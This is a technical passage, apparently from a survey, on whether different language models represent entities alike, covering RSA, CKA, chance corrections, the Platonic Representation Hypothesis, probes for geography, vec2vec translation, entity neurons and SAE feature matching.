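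Spearman's correlation is only 0.5 here, because ranking makes the small gap between 2 and 2.24 count as much as the larger gap between 1 and 2. But it can still be high when two representations differ in which points are closest together. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, simulated two representations of 20 points in five classes. Both had the same class centres, but the members of each class had exchanged places. RSA with ranks was 0.93, but −0.16 when Wu and Khosla restricted the comparison to nearest neighbours.

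They also simulated the opposite case, in which every class kept its internal arrangement but the classes moved relative to one another. The local score was 1.00 and the global score was 0.14, so neither kind of score can substitute for the other.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the recent work with these measures tests a proposal from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training objective and whether they learn from text or pictures. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of one scene, and a model that learns enough from either kind should recover the same scene.

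Huh and colleagues offer several reasons to expect this. Training a model on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger models can also express more functions, so two of them are more likely to both find the best solution, if there is one.

The Platonic hypothesis overlaps with the natural abstraction account but predicts more. Natural latents only have to hold the same information. Huh and colleagues characterise a representation by the similarities it assigns to pairs of inputs, so their hypothesis predicts that models will also arrange that information in similar ways. Two models could therefore satisfy the theorem about natural latents and still be evidence against the Platonic hypothesis.

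"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. It also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 Wikipedia images and the language models the captions, then measuring the overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours and those of its caption. Language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbours in common with the vision models.

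"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first used CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. It then switched to comparing nearest neighbours, on the grounds that the precise similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That seems right for some purposes. But choosing a measure after another gave a weak result is a reason for caution, and later tests have mostly examined how far the conclusion depends on that choice.

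### Correcting for chance

Unrelated representations can score above zero on some measures. If we shuffle the names in one model, so that its vector for Paris is paired with the other model's vector for a random city, the expected neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ items, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

The chance level of CKA can be much higher. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average over all shuffles as

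$$\frac{\sqrt{P_A P_B}}{n-1}, \qquad P = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the amounts of variation along a model's principal directions. $P$ is roughly the number of directions that the model uses. For vectors of $d$ independent random numbers, the formula gives a chance level of about $d/(n+d)$. Two models with 4,096 random numbers for each of 1,000 entities would therefore score about 0.8. Real hidden states use far fewer directions than that, so their chance level is lower, but it isn't negligible.

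In the example of the four invented cities, the two models have a CKA of 0.64, which is exactly the chance level even though it looks like moderate agreement. Model A puts every city at the same distance from every other, so shuffling its labels doesn't change the score.

In Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the correction begins with a few hundred such shuffles. Let $\tau$ be a score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

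$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right),$$

which leaves a perfect score at 1 and turns anything that chance could easily produce into 0. They also correct for a second problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores can be well above the average one. Gröger and colleagues therefore search for the best match in every shuffle too.

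They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are near each other, but that there is little evidence that they are converging on the overall arrangement of items. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

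Shi and colleagues dispute the second half of this conclusion. The best match may come from one pair of layers and the highest chance score from another, so the correction can subtract too much. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.60 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large model's is 0.70 with a threshold of 0.50. The corrected scores are 0.43 and 0.40, so the increase becomes a decrease. Similarly, the correction changed the trend for the first Llama models from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, the corrected CKA trend kept its sign in all four model families they tested. They consider global convergence an open question. That seems fair, especially since the way they rescaled the vectors beforehand could also reverse a trend.

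You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and doesn't depend on exact distances, while CKA is global and does. To separate these differences, they built a global measure that doesn't depend on exact distances. They found the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model, then counted the links that two models share. After the same correction, this measure rose with model ability, as neighbour overlap did. When they also required the distances to match, agreement weakened on both the local and the global measure.

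But the shortest network always includes a link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that the models shared, so most of this "global" agreement is local. This problem doesn't affect the finding that models agree better about which items are close than about how close they are.

### How near is a neighbour?

How similar an item's ten nearest neighbours are to it depends partly on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 captions, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, and some may be included only because the collection contains nothing more similar. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of images and captions with larger collections. The overlap for ten neighbours was 0.135 with 1,024 items and 0.008 with 15 million. When the neighbourhood grew with the collection, so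 that it always held 1% of the items, the overlap stayed about the same.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share only a coarse arrangement. For a photograph of a car, the closest match in a vision model, given enough pictures, may be another car in the same pose, while the closest match in a language model is a caption about the same make of car. They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when ability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

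The decline was much smaller for two models of the same type. In the larger collections, pairs such as the 3- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62. Shi and colleagues found almost no decline between copies of a small language model, Pythia-410M, that differed only in their random starting points. The large decline between pictures and text is therefore not evidence that two language models would disagree about the close neighbours of Paris. But because overlap can fall as the collection grows, an overlap measured on 500 cities can't be compared with one measured on 50,000 unless $k$ is the same share of both lists.

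Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models, from older ones such as GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, using sentences from the web. To measure local agreement, they kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one model, then correlated the models' rankings of those pairs by distance. The correlation was about 0.10 with neighbourhoods of 0.5% of the sentences, 0.31 with neighbourhoods of 20%, and 0.53 over all pairs.

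The figure of 0.10 probably understates local agreement. A pair qualifies if it is close in either model, so if the two models were unrelated, nearly every pair in the sample would be close in one and at a random distance in the other. We can calculate the correlation this would produce. Let the ranks run from 0 to 1. In each model, half the pairs have a rank near 0 and half have a random rank, so the mean is 1/4 and the variance is $1/6 - 1/16$. The product of a pair's two ranks is always near 0, so the covariance is $-1/16$ and

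$$r = \frac{-1/16}{1/6-1/16} = -0.6.$$

By this estimate, the score expected by chance for the smallest neighbourhoods is well below zero, and 0.10 is some way above it. Wu and Khosla also used a second weighting, which avoids this bias by multiplying one weight from each model. It also showed weaker agreement in small neighbourhoods, so the pattern seems real.

A second reason for low local scores is that close pairs all have similar distances. If the distances in one model equal those in the other plus random noise, the correlation is $s/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, where $s$ is the spread of the distances and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. When $s = \sigma$, the correlation is 0.71. If we keep only close pairs, and their distances have a fifth of that spread, the correlation drops to 0.20 with the same noise. Two models can therefore agree less about the order of nearby items even when the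 noise in those distances is no larger.

### Why the two local results don't conflict

Gröger and colleagues find that local agreement is what survives, and Wu and Khosla find that local agreement is weak. These sound like opposite results, but they answer different questions. Gröger and colleagues ask whether agreement rises as models become more capable. Wu and Khosla take a given pair of models and ask whether they agree more about the broad arrangement or about close neighbours. With invented scores, both can be true:

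| | Local agreement | Global agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Two strong models | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Only local agreement rises with model ability, but global agreement is still higher in both rows. Wu and Khosla make the same point about their own results. The studies also differ in what they compare and how. Gröger and colleagues pair vision models with language models and count shared neighbours, while Wu and Khosla pair language models with each other and correlate distances.

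### Models that have learned nothing

Shuffling names removes every connection between two models, including those that don't come from learning. Two models receive the same text and usually process it with similar architectures. Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much agreement these similarities produce without learning in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and then to versions of the models with random parameters.

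| | CKA | Overlap of five nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |

The untrained models agreed more on both measures. Chance can't explain the neighbour overlap, since random neighbours would give less than 0.01. A more likely explanation is that a random network still gives similar vectors to similar inputs. Its attention spreads almost evenly over the text, so the final hidden state is roughly a scrambled average of the tokens. Two problems that share many words therefore end up close together in every such network.

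So a CKA of 0.8 between two trained models is not evidence that they have learned the same thing without a baseline for comparison. Usama and Chang go further and conclude that training drives models apart from a similar starting point, but their other results make this less clear. In the middle layers, their trained models had a CKA of 0.944, higher than the average for untrained models. In the later layers, after the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be right, the CKA was 0.274. Training may mainly separate models in the layers where each prepares its own output. If so, that would be a good reason to compare entities in early or middle layers, where models resolve names.

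Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.000 before the first layer, which they attribute to the models' different tokenizers. I expect different tokenizers to give a low score but not an exact zero, because the chance level is positive. They took each vector from the last token of a prompt. If every prompt ended with the same token, all 800 vectors would be identical before the first layer, with no variation to compare.

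### Controls for a comparison of entities

Suppose two models have an RSA of 0.94 on a list of rivers and composers. The usual chance baseline shuffles all the names, which gives an average correlation of zero, so 0.94 looks high. But this shuffle mixes rivers with composers, so it only tests whether the models agree about anything at all. To test whether they agree about individuals, we should shuffle rivers only among rivers and composers only among composers. In the example with Strauss and Smetana, there are four such shuffles. Two give a correlation of 1 and two give 0.94, so the models' actual score is below the chance average of 0.97. Gröger and colleagues also note that when data are grouped, shuffles should preserve the groups.

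An untrained baseline should use the same names, tokenizers and layers as the trained comparison. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one can still miss a change in what the models agree on. An untrained network may put New York near New Orleans because both names begin with "New", while a trained one may put New York near Boston. Two trained models could then score no higher than two untrained ones, even though they agree on geography rather than spelling. A more informative test is whether the trained models still agree after controlling for the distances in the untrained ones.

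Comparing entities within one kind removes the easiest source of agreement. Koepke and colleagues did this with pictures from 1,000 classes, where each picture had a long written description. Within a class, the distances between descriptions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 across six language models. Language models can therefore agree almost perfectly about fine differences within a kind when the text spells them out. A bare name doesn't, so the models have to rely on what they learned in training. Wu and Khosla's nearest equivalent used sets of sentences that describe the same relation between different entities. These gave 0.44, compared with 0.48 for a varied set of sentences.

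"One kind" is also a matter of degree. Two models may agree about a list of cities only because both group them by country, which is the same problem as with rivers and composers on a smaller scale. A list of towns in one region would be a harder test. Comparing only within kinds also misses some disagreements. Strauss and Smetana are 1 apart in both models, so comparing the composers alone can't reveal the swap. With any number of composers, one model's arrangement could be a mirror image of the other's, with every distance between composers the same and every link to the rivers wrong.

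Agreement may also depend on how often a name appears in text. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. They suggest that a model's vector for a rare word is a noisier estimate because it is based on fewer examples. If the same is true of names, an average over famous and obscure entities will depend on the proportion of each. Removing this effect would be a mistake, since the natural abstraction account predicts something like it, but researchers can report agreement separately for each level of frequency.

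Spelling is the hardest thing to rule out, because both models read the same letters. When Wu and Khosla gave their models lists of invented words with no meaning or sentence structure, RSA was still 0.31. One remedy is to build a third table of distances from the spellings alone, for example with the measure of spelling difference that Sakata and colleagues used. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the two models' distances, and $r_{AS}$ and $r_{BS}$ are their correlations with the spelling distances, the agreement that remains is the partial correlation

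$$r_{AB\cdot S} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AS}\,r_{BS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AS}^2)(1-r_{BS}^2)}}.$$

If $r_{AB}=0.5$ and each model's correlation with the spelling measure is 0.6, the partial correlation is only 0.22. This correction removes only what the spelling measure captures. Two models may both infer that a village is in Wales from a name that shares few letters with other Welsh names. A stricter test would give the two models different names for the same entities, such as "Pelé" to one and his full name to the other. Shared letters would then contribute little to the agreement, although a low score could also mean that one model doesn't connect the two names.

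## Do different models place the same entities in the same arrangement?

The most direct evidence comes from Sakata and colleagues, who used RSA to compare the five models from their clustering study: GPT-2, Llama 2-7B, Llama 2-13B, Llama 3-8B and Mistral-7B. They took each model's hidden states from the layer that had separated entities best (layer 6 in GPT-2, layer 9 in Llama 2-13B and layer 8 in the other three) and again used linear discriminant analysis to reduce each state to 20 numbers. Then they sampled 100,000 mentions at random and computed rank correlations between the models' distances for the nearly five billion pairs of mentions.

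The language models arranged entities more like one another than like FastText, the older system that ignores context. The arrangements in the two Llama 2 models, Llama 3-8B and Mistral-7B were also more similar to one another than to GPT-2's. Sakata and colleagues infer that larger and more capable models converge on similar arrangements.

### What the reduction changes

Linear discriminant analysis first rescales the hidden states so that mentions of the same entity scatter equally in every direction. It then reduces the number of dimensions by keeping the directions that best separate the entities. If one model's hidden states were another's multiplied by any invertible matrix, the rescaling would cancel the matrix's effect and RSA would be 1.

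This makes the test more forgiving than ordinary RSA. In the table of four cities, Paris is 2 from Lyon and 6 from Rome in Model B. Stretching the second coordinate tenfold would put Paris 20 from Lyon but leave it 6 from Rome, so its nearest neighbour would change. The reduction would still make the two versions identical, provided that the stretch also applied to the scatter of mentions around each city. The result is therefore evidence that the models hold similar information about entities in a linear form, but weaker evidence that the distances between their hidden states are similar.

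The reduction used the same entity labels in every model, which might create agreement by pulling the same mentions together each time, but I think this matters less than it seems. With 7,877 entities, if each had the same number of mentions, only about one pair of mentions in 8,000 would refer to the same entity. The correlation therefore depends almost entirely on the distances between different entities, which the labels don't specify. It would still be safer to choose the 20 directions using half of the entities and compute RSA on the other half.

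A bigger problem is that the hidden states again came from a second reading of each sentence, so they could include information about the entity from the sentence itself. If a sentence describes someone as a Norwegian skier, both models can represent a Norwegian skier even if neither has any stored facts about the person. FastText can't use the sentence this way, which may explain part of its lower agreement with the others. Sakata and colleagues also didn't compare people only with people or cities only with cities, so the agreement between models may mostly reflect which kind of thing each name refers to.

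### One weak model is not a trend

Of the ten pairs among the study's five models, the four that include GPT-2 scored lower on agreement than the other six. This is the evidence that agreement grows with ability. But GPT-2 is the only weak model in the study, so we can't tell whether weak models disagree with each other.

GPT-2 differs from the other models in more than ability. It has 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state, while Llama 2-7B, Llama 3-8B and Mistral-7B all have 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per hidden state and 32 attention heads per layer. Meta trained three of the four larger models, and all the test sentences were in English. The four larger models might agree because they are built alike and learned from similar text.

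Sakata and colleagues also point to how well all the models separate entities, and suggest that the models are approaching the real structure of the world, in which two mentions either refer to the same thing or don't. But models can separate entities well without arranging them alike. The invented Models A and B both keep all four cities apart, yet their CKA is exactly what chance would give. In the real data, GPT-2 and FastText separate the entities in the full data set equally well in 20 dimensions, each with an F1 score of 0.85, but GPT-2's arrangement is closer to those of the larger models.

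### Fifty sentences with the same relation

Wu and Khosla came closer to holding the kind of thing fixed by using sentences that describe the same relation between different entities. A language model wrote 150 groups of 50 such sentences. They compared models on each group separately, and their RSA of 0.44 for these sentences is an average over groups and pairs of models. The 0.48 for varied sentences is an average over the starting sentences of all five types of group they tested.

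Agreement between models hardly falls when every sentence describes the same sort of situation. If the similarity were only in how the models represent broad topics, we would expect a much larger drop. On two other measures, which fit a rotation or a general linear map between the models, agreement is as high for the entity groups as for the varied sentences, or higher.

It is much less clear that this agreement is about individual entities. Wu and Khosla averaged the hidden states of all the words in a sentence, so the name contributes only part of each vector. They also told the language model that wrote the sentences to avoid brands, politics and personal information. This rules out most companies and politicians, and probably most other real people, so the test may contain very few entities that a model could have learned about in training. Two models could score well just by representing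 the ordinary meanings of the words alike.

Differences between layers fit this explanation. The entity groups scored above the varied sentences in the earliest layers and below them in later ones. Wu and Khosla also found that scrambling the word order of one model's sentences barely reduces agreement in the first layer but reduces it a lot in later layers. Early agreement therefore seems to reflect which words are present, and sentences about different entities contain different words.

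The average also combines different kinds of models. Eight of the 16 are models like BERT, which read text in both directions, and two are versions of GPT-2. The other six are recent Llama, Qwen or Mistral models, so only 15 of the 120 pairs compare two recent models. The average of 0.44 could therefore be too high or too low for two current models.

### A map inside the model

Places are a useful test case because we know their true arrangement. If two models' arrangements both closely matched the real map, they would also have to match each other to some extent, and we could work out how much without comparing them directly.

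Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for such a map in three Llama 2 models and six smaller Pythia models. They gave each model place names and saved the hidden state at the last token. Then they trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these states, and tested it on places left out of its training data. They did the same with dates, such as the years historical figures died. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probes predicted, with 1 being a perfect score.

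| | World (39,585 places) | United States (29,997) | New York City (19,838) | Death years (37,539 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

Larger models did better on every list. The Pythia models did clearly worse than Llama, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on far less text (300 billion tokens against 2 trillion). Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, so the information is available in a linear form.

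Suppose that two models' predictions correlate with the truth at $r_A$ and $r_B$. Then their correlation with each other is at least

$$r_A r_B - \sqrt{(1-r_A^2)(1-r_B^2)}.$$

If we treat the R² values as applying to latitude and longitude separately, the predictions from Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-70B for places around the world must correlate at 0.79 or more. For places in New York City, the formula gives a minimum of −0.43, so the R² values don't guarantee any agreement. The natural abstraction account roughly predicts that this guarantee would disappear for obscure places, since far more texts locate Paris than a particular school in Queens. The two models come from one family, though, so comparing them is not a good test of whether separately designed models agree.

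### Countries or coordinates?

Gurnee and Tegmark raise an objection to their own result. A model might have one direction for each country without representing where the countries are. A probe could then learn to multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude. It would put every French town at the centre of France and score well, but the geography would come from the probe's training labels.

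To test this, they trained probes with one country left out, then used them to locate places in that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so random guessing scores 0.5. For Llama 2-70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. If the model had only unrelated directions for countries, the probe would have had no basis for locating the missing one.

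They call this weak evidence that the model represents position, because broader groupings such as continents could produce the same result. For death years, leaving out a century made almost no difference to the error (0.115 against 0.119). For New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to guessing. A model may represent which borough some places are in without representing their detailed locations.

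The names also helped, because about a quarter of the places in the world list came with the name of a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". A model can locate that county fairly well by knowing where Iowa is, even if it has never read about the county. The list includes only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years, so it can't be used to test very obscure ones.

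*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later applied a new type of probe to one of these models, Llama 2-7B, using release dates and American places from the same data. The probe fits several curved functions of the date at once, so it can find a curved line in the hidden states where an ordinary linear probe finds only a straight axis. Two models could therefore represent dates in the same order but along differently curved lines. Checking this would require applying the same probe to a second model.

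### How much of the arrangement is geography?

Even if two models each contain a perfect map, their hidden states can be arranged very differently. For example, a linear probe could recover each city's exact coordinates from Model A even though all four cities are equally far apart in its hidden states.

RSA can also find little agreement between models in which probes find the same map, because the map is only a small part of what a hidden state contains. Suppose each model's hidden states vary equally and independently in 200 directions. Two directions hold a perfect map, and the other 198 hold information unrelated to anything in the other model. Each direction contributes equally to the squared distances between places, so the correlation between the two models' squared distances is about 2/200, or 0.01. Probes would find the same map in both models, but RSA would find almost no agreement.

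In real models, geography seems to account for a larger share of the variation than this. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on only the main directions of variation in the hidden states, and concluded that position must account for enough variation to appear among the top dozen directions, so RSA would detect some of it. But they also found that the first several directions separated different types of entity. If other models are similar, RSA on a mixed list of places would mostly measure whether the models agree about which places are cities and which are lakes.

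The map does connect these types. When Gurnee and Tegmark left one type of place, such as natural landmarks, out of a probe's training data, the probe still located places of that type fairly well (an average error of 0.15 on the world list for Llama 2-70B, compared with 0.11 when the type was included). So a good map contains information about which lake is near which city. Two models that share such a map must have some relations between types in common, unlike the two invented models, which differed on every relation between the composers and the rivers.

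### Translation without a dictionary

Another kind of experiment tries to match individual items between two models using only the arrangement of their vectors. Suppose we don't know which vector in the first model corresponds to which in the second. If both models arrange the items alike, we may be able to find the matches by aligning the two sets of vectors.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine can find similar texts. Their method, vec2vec, trains a network to translate vectors from one model's space to another's, using a million texts from each side with no text in common. It learns under three main pressures:

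- A second network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- Translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original.
- Two vectors that are similar before translation should be about as similar afterwards.

They then translated the vectors of new texts and checked whether each one was closest to the correct text among 8,192 candidates. For models built on different base networks, 82% to 100% were. Without translation, accuracy was zero. When they removed the third requirement for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero, which suggests that the method depends on similarities between the models.

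This is impressive because the method had no examples of matching texts to learn from. But training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. The translator is also nonlinear, so it can bend one space to fit the other even if the original distances don't match exactly. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations, which would be a stricter test of whether the arrangements match.

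The results also show that average similarity can be misleading. For one pair of models, an older matching method produced vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the correct ones but never found the right text, while the vec2vec translations averaged 0.87 and found it 95% of the time. Presumably all the vectors in that space point in roughly the same direction, so even a wrong vector has a high cosine similarity to the correct one.

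### When the texts resemble one another

Jha and colleagues trained the translators on questions and answers from Wikipedia, which cover many topics. A text about volcanoes is easy to tell from one about tax law, so matching such texts is a little like distinguishing entities of different types, such as rivers and composers. Patient records are a harder test because they are all the same kind of text.

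Jha and colleagues applied the same translators to 8,192 such records. Accuracy between models with different base networks fell to between 1% and 60%. For the worst pair, it fell from 84% on Wikipedia text to 1% on the records, while the average cosine hardly changed (0.83 and 0.82). The translated vectors were apparently in the right region but rarely closest to the right patient's record. Chance accuracy would be about 0.01%, so even the worst pair's translations kept some information about individual records.

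The drop could mean that models agree about kinds and disagree about individuals, but unfamiliar text could also have caused it by itself, because the translators had never seen medical text. Tweets were also unfamiliar, yet accuracy on them was between 53% and 100%, and mostly above 90%. That suggests the similarity of the records matters too, although there were only 800 tweets to choose between and tweets are probably closer to Wikipedia than medical notes are. Training a translator on medical records would separate the two explanations.

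Failure to match is also generally weak evidence of disagreement, because even identical arrangements can fail to match if they are symmetrical. The four cities in Model B, for example, form a rectangle, which we can lay over an identical copy of itself in four ways. One way pairs every city with itself, and the other three pair every city with a different one. Without labels, we would therefore match one city in four on average, the same as guessing. Real data are less symmetrical, but the members of one kind may be spread out so evenly that their arrangement gives few clues about which is which.

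The method also needs a lot of data. Jha and colleagues got 81% accuracy with 50,000 vectors from one of the two models, but only 1% with 10,000. A country has far too few well-known cities to train a translator on, but researchers could train one on a large mixture of entities and then test it on cities alone.

These are also vectors for whole documents. Developers train embedding models to put similar texts close together, which shapes the distances that vec2vec relies on. A language model's basic training doesn't directly reward it for putting similar entities close together. An embedding model also doesn't need to have learned about an entity, because the document describes it. Jha and colleagues recovered some names, including a garbled "Enron", from translated vectors of emails, but the emails contained those names.

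### Individuals of one kind

None of the experiments above gives two separately trained language models only the names of many entities of one kind and tests whether both models place the same entities close together. Koepke and colleagues found near-perfect agreement between language models within single classes of pictures, but they gave the models long descriptions rather than names alone.

The place lists that Gurnee and Tegmark collected would suit such a test. We could take American cities, leave out any name that includes its state, and compare the distances between them in, for example, a Llama model and a Qwen model. We would control for spelling and for the real distances between the cities, and shuffle cities only within their own state as a baseline. If the two models' distances still matched more closely than the shuffled ones, both models would represent something about individual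 cities besides their location, such as that Las Vegas and Atlantic City both have casinos.

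## Do different models use the same internal parts for the same entity?

Two models could both represent Las Vegas as similar to Atlantic City while using completely different neurons. Yona and colleagues come closest to testing whether models have matching parts for named entities, because they searched for entity cells in seven models.

### Entity cells outside Qwen2.5

Besides Qwen2.5-7B, they searched its chat version (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), the newer Qwen3-8B, and four models from other developers, using the same 200 popular entities for each model.

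The search would yield 200 candidates even in a model with no entity cells, so the suppression and activation tests again matter most. For this comparison, the researchers activated up to five of an entity's top neurons. The entity passes if activating them gives the right answer at least 30% of the probability it has with the real name, and clearly more than activating another entity's neurons does.

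| | Passed suppression, of 200 | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In each of these models, some entities pass both tests, so entity cells aren't unique to Qwen2.5. But in Llama and Mistral, even famous entities rarely have them. In OLMo, 62% of the entities that passed the suppression test also passed the activation test, compared with 57% in Qwen2.5. However, when Yona and colleagues suppressed one entity's neuron in OLMo, recall about the control entity also got worse, so OLMo's neurons may be less specific.

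They also repeated the search with misspellings, abbreviations and other scripts. The same neuron ranked first in 50% of attempts in Llama, 40% in Mistral and 30% in OLMo and OpenLLaMA. These figures rest on very few attempts, but Llama does best here and OLMo does badly, which is odd because the activation results were the reverse. Outside the Qwen family, responding to several forms of a name and triggering recall don't seem to go together.

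The neurons' depth also varies between models. Yona and colleagues report that candidate neurons cluster in early layers in all seven models, but are more spread out and tend to lie deeper in the four models from other developers. Differences in tokenizers may explain part of this, because a name split into more pieces takes more layers to assemble.

Some clustering in early layers would also be likely without any entity cells. The score is higher for neurons that respond equally to "The origin of Paris" and "The role of Paris". In early layers, less information from "origin" or "role" has reached the position of "Paris", so activations there should vary less between the two prompts. Finding high-scoring neurons at a similar depth in two models is therefore weak evidence that the models work in the same way.

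It is even harder to tell whether the cells have the same function in different models, because the researchers tested each model separately. One simple check would be to compare which entities pass suppression in Llama and Mistral, but Yona and colleagues give only the totals, which are 40 of 200 for each model. If passing had nothing to do with the entity, the two lists should share about 40 × 40 / 200 = 8 names. A much larger overlap would suggest that some entities tend to get their own neuron in any model, perhaps because they appear so often in text.

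### Inherited neurons

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has the same top neuron as Qwen2.5-7B for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its neurons pass the suppression test. This is good evidence that ordinary chat training leaves these neurons mostly unchanged. The similarity isn't convergence, because the chat model started as a copy of the base model.

Qwen3-8B is a better test, because it has a different number of layers and didn't start as a copy of Qwen2.5. Its candidates also lie in early layers, but changing them has weaker effects. Only 42 entities both passed suppression and had a question the model could answer, compared with 79 in Qwen2.5. Suppressing Obama's neuron gave noisy results, so the researchers also show London's. They chose London because its results were cleaner, so it is weak evidence about the typical entity.

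The layers of the top neurons for six entities can be compared directly.

| | Obama | Trump | Paris | London | Beijing | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

None of the six is in the same layer in both models. Qwen3 has 36 layers and Qwen2.5 has 28, but the difference in layer count can't explain this, because Obama and London moved to an earlier layer and the other four to a later one. So even two models from the same company seem to match only in the general region where they represent an entity.

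### Neurons that match across training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024) tested how closely neurons match across five copies of GPT-2 medium that had the same design and training data but different random starting points. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated best with its own over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they repeated this after randomly rotating the other copies' neurons. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

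Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, qualified as universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Universal neurons usually have a clear meaning. Some respond to a particular letter, some to a comma just before the current token, and some to medical text. They also seem to be important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, found that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

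It would be tempting to conclude that neurons for Obama or Paris rarely match either, but this method could hardly detect them. Suppose two copies each have a neuron for the same person. Both neurons have an extra activation of $a$ on the share $p$ of tokens that mention the person, and otherwise vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. When $p$ is small, their correlation is about

$$r = \frac{p\,a^2}{p\,a^2+\sigma^2}.$$

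If $a$ is 10 standard deviations and the name makes up one token in 100,000, the correlation is about 0.001, even though the two neurons match perfectly on the name. The name would have to make up 1% of all text for the correlation to reach 0.5. On a list of 20 names, where each name is 5% of the data, the same neurons would correlate at about 0.83. So the low share of universal neurons is not evidence that models lack matching entity cells, unless those cells are almost inactive on all other text. A comparison on names alone would be a much better test.

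### Pairing SAE features

Researchers have also tried to match SAE features instead of neurons. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) pair features from two models, then compare how the pairs are arranged. They run the same text through two models with the same tokenizer and match each feature in one model's SAE to the feature in the other's whose activations correlate with it best. They drop features that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, drop pairs whose most activating tokens share no word, and keep only one-to-one pairs. This typically leaves about 20% of pairs.

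They then compare the directions of the paired features, using RSA and a second measure, SVCCA. SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the linear combinations of the two sets that correlate best, and averages those correlations. It is less strict than RSA, because the score drops only slightly if one model's arrangement is a stretched or sheared version of the other's.

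The features in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the features randomly. RSA, which compares the distances between features, was only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero. So the two sets of features are related, but the distances between features match much less well than the SVCCA score suggests.

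Lan and colleagues also looked at groups of features with related meanings. The table gives SVCCA scores for one pair of layers from Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and one pair from the first and second generations of Gemma 2B. The shuffled scores come from mixing up the feature pairs within each group.

| | Pythia, matched | Pythia, shuffled | Gemma, matched | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
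| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
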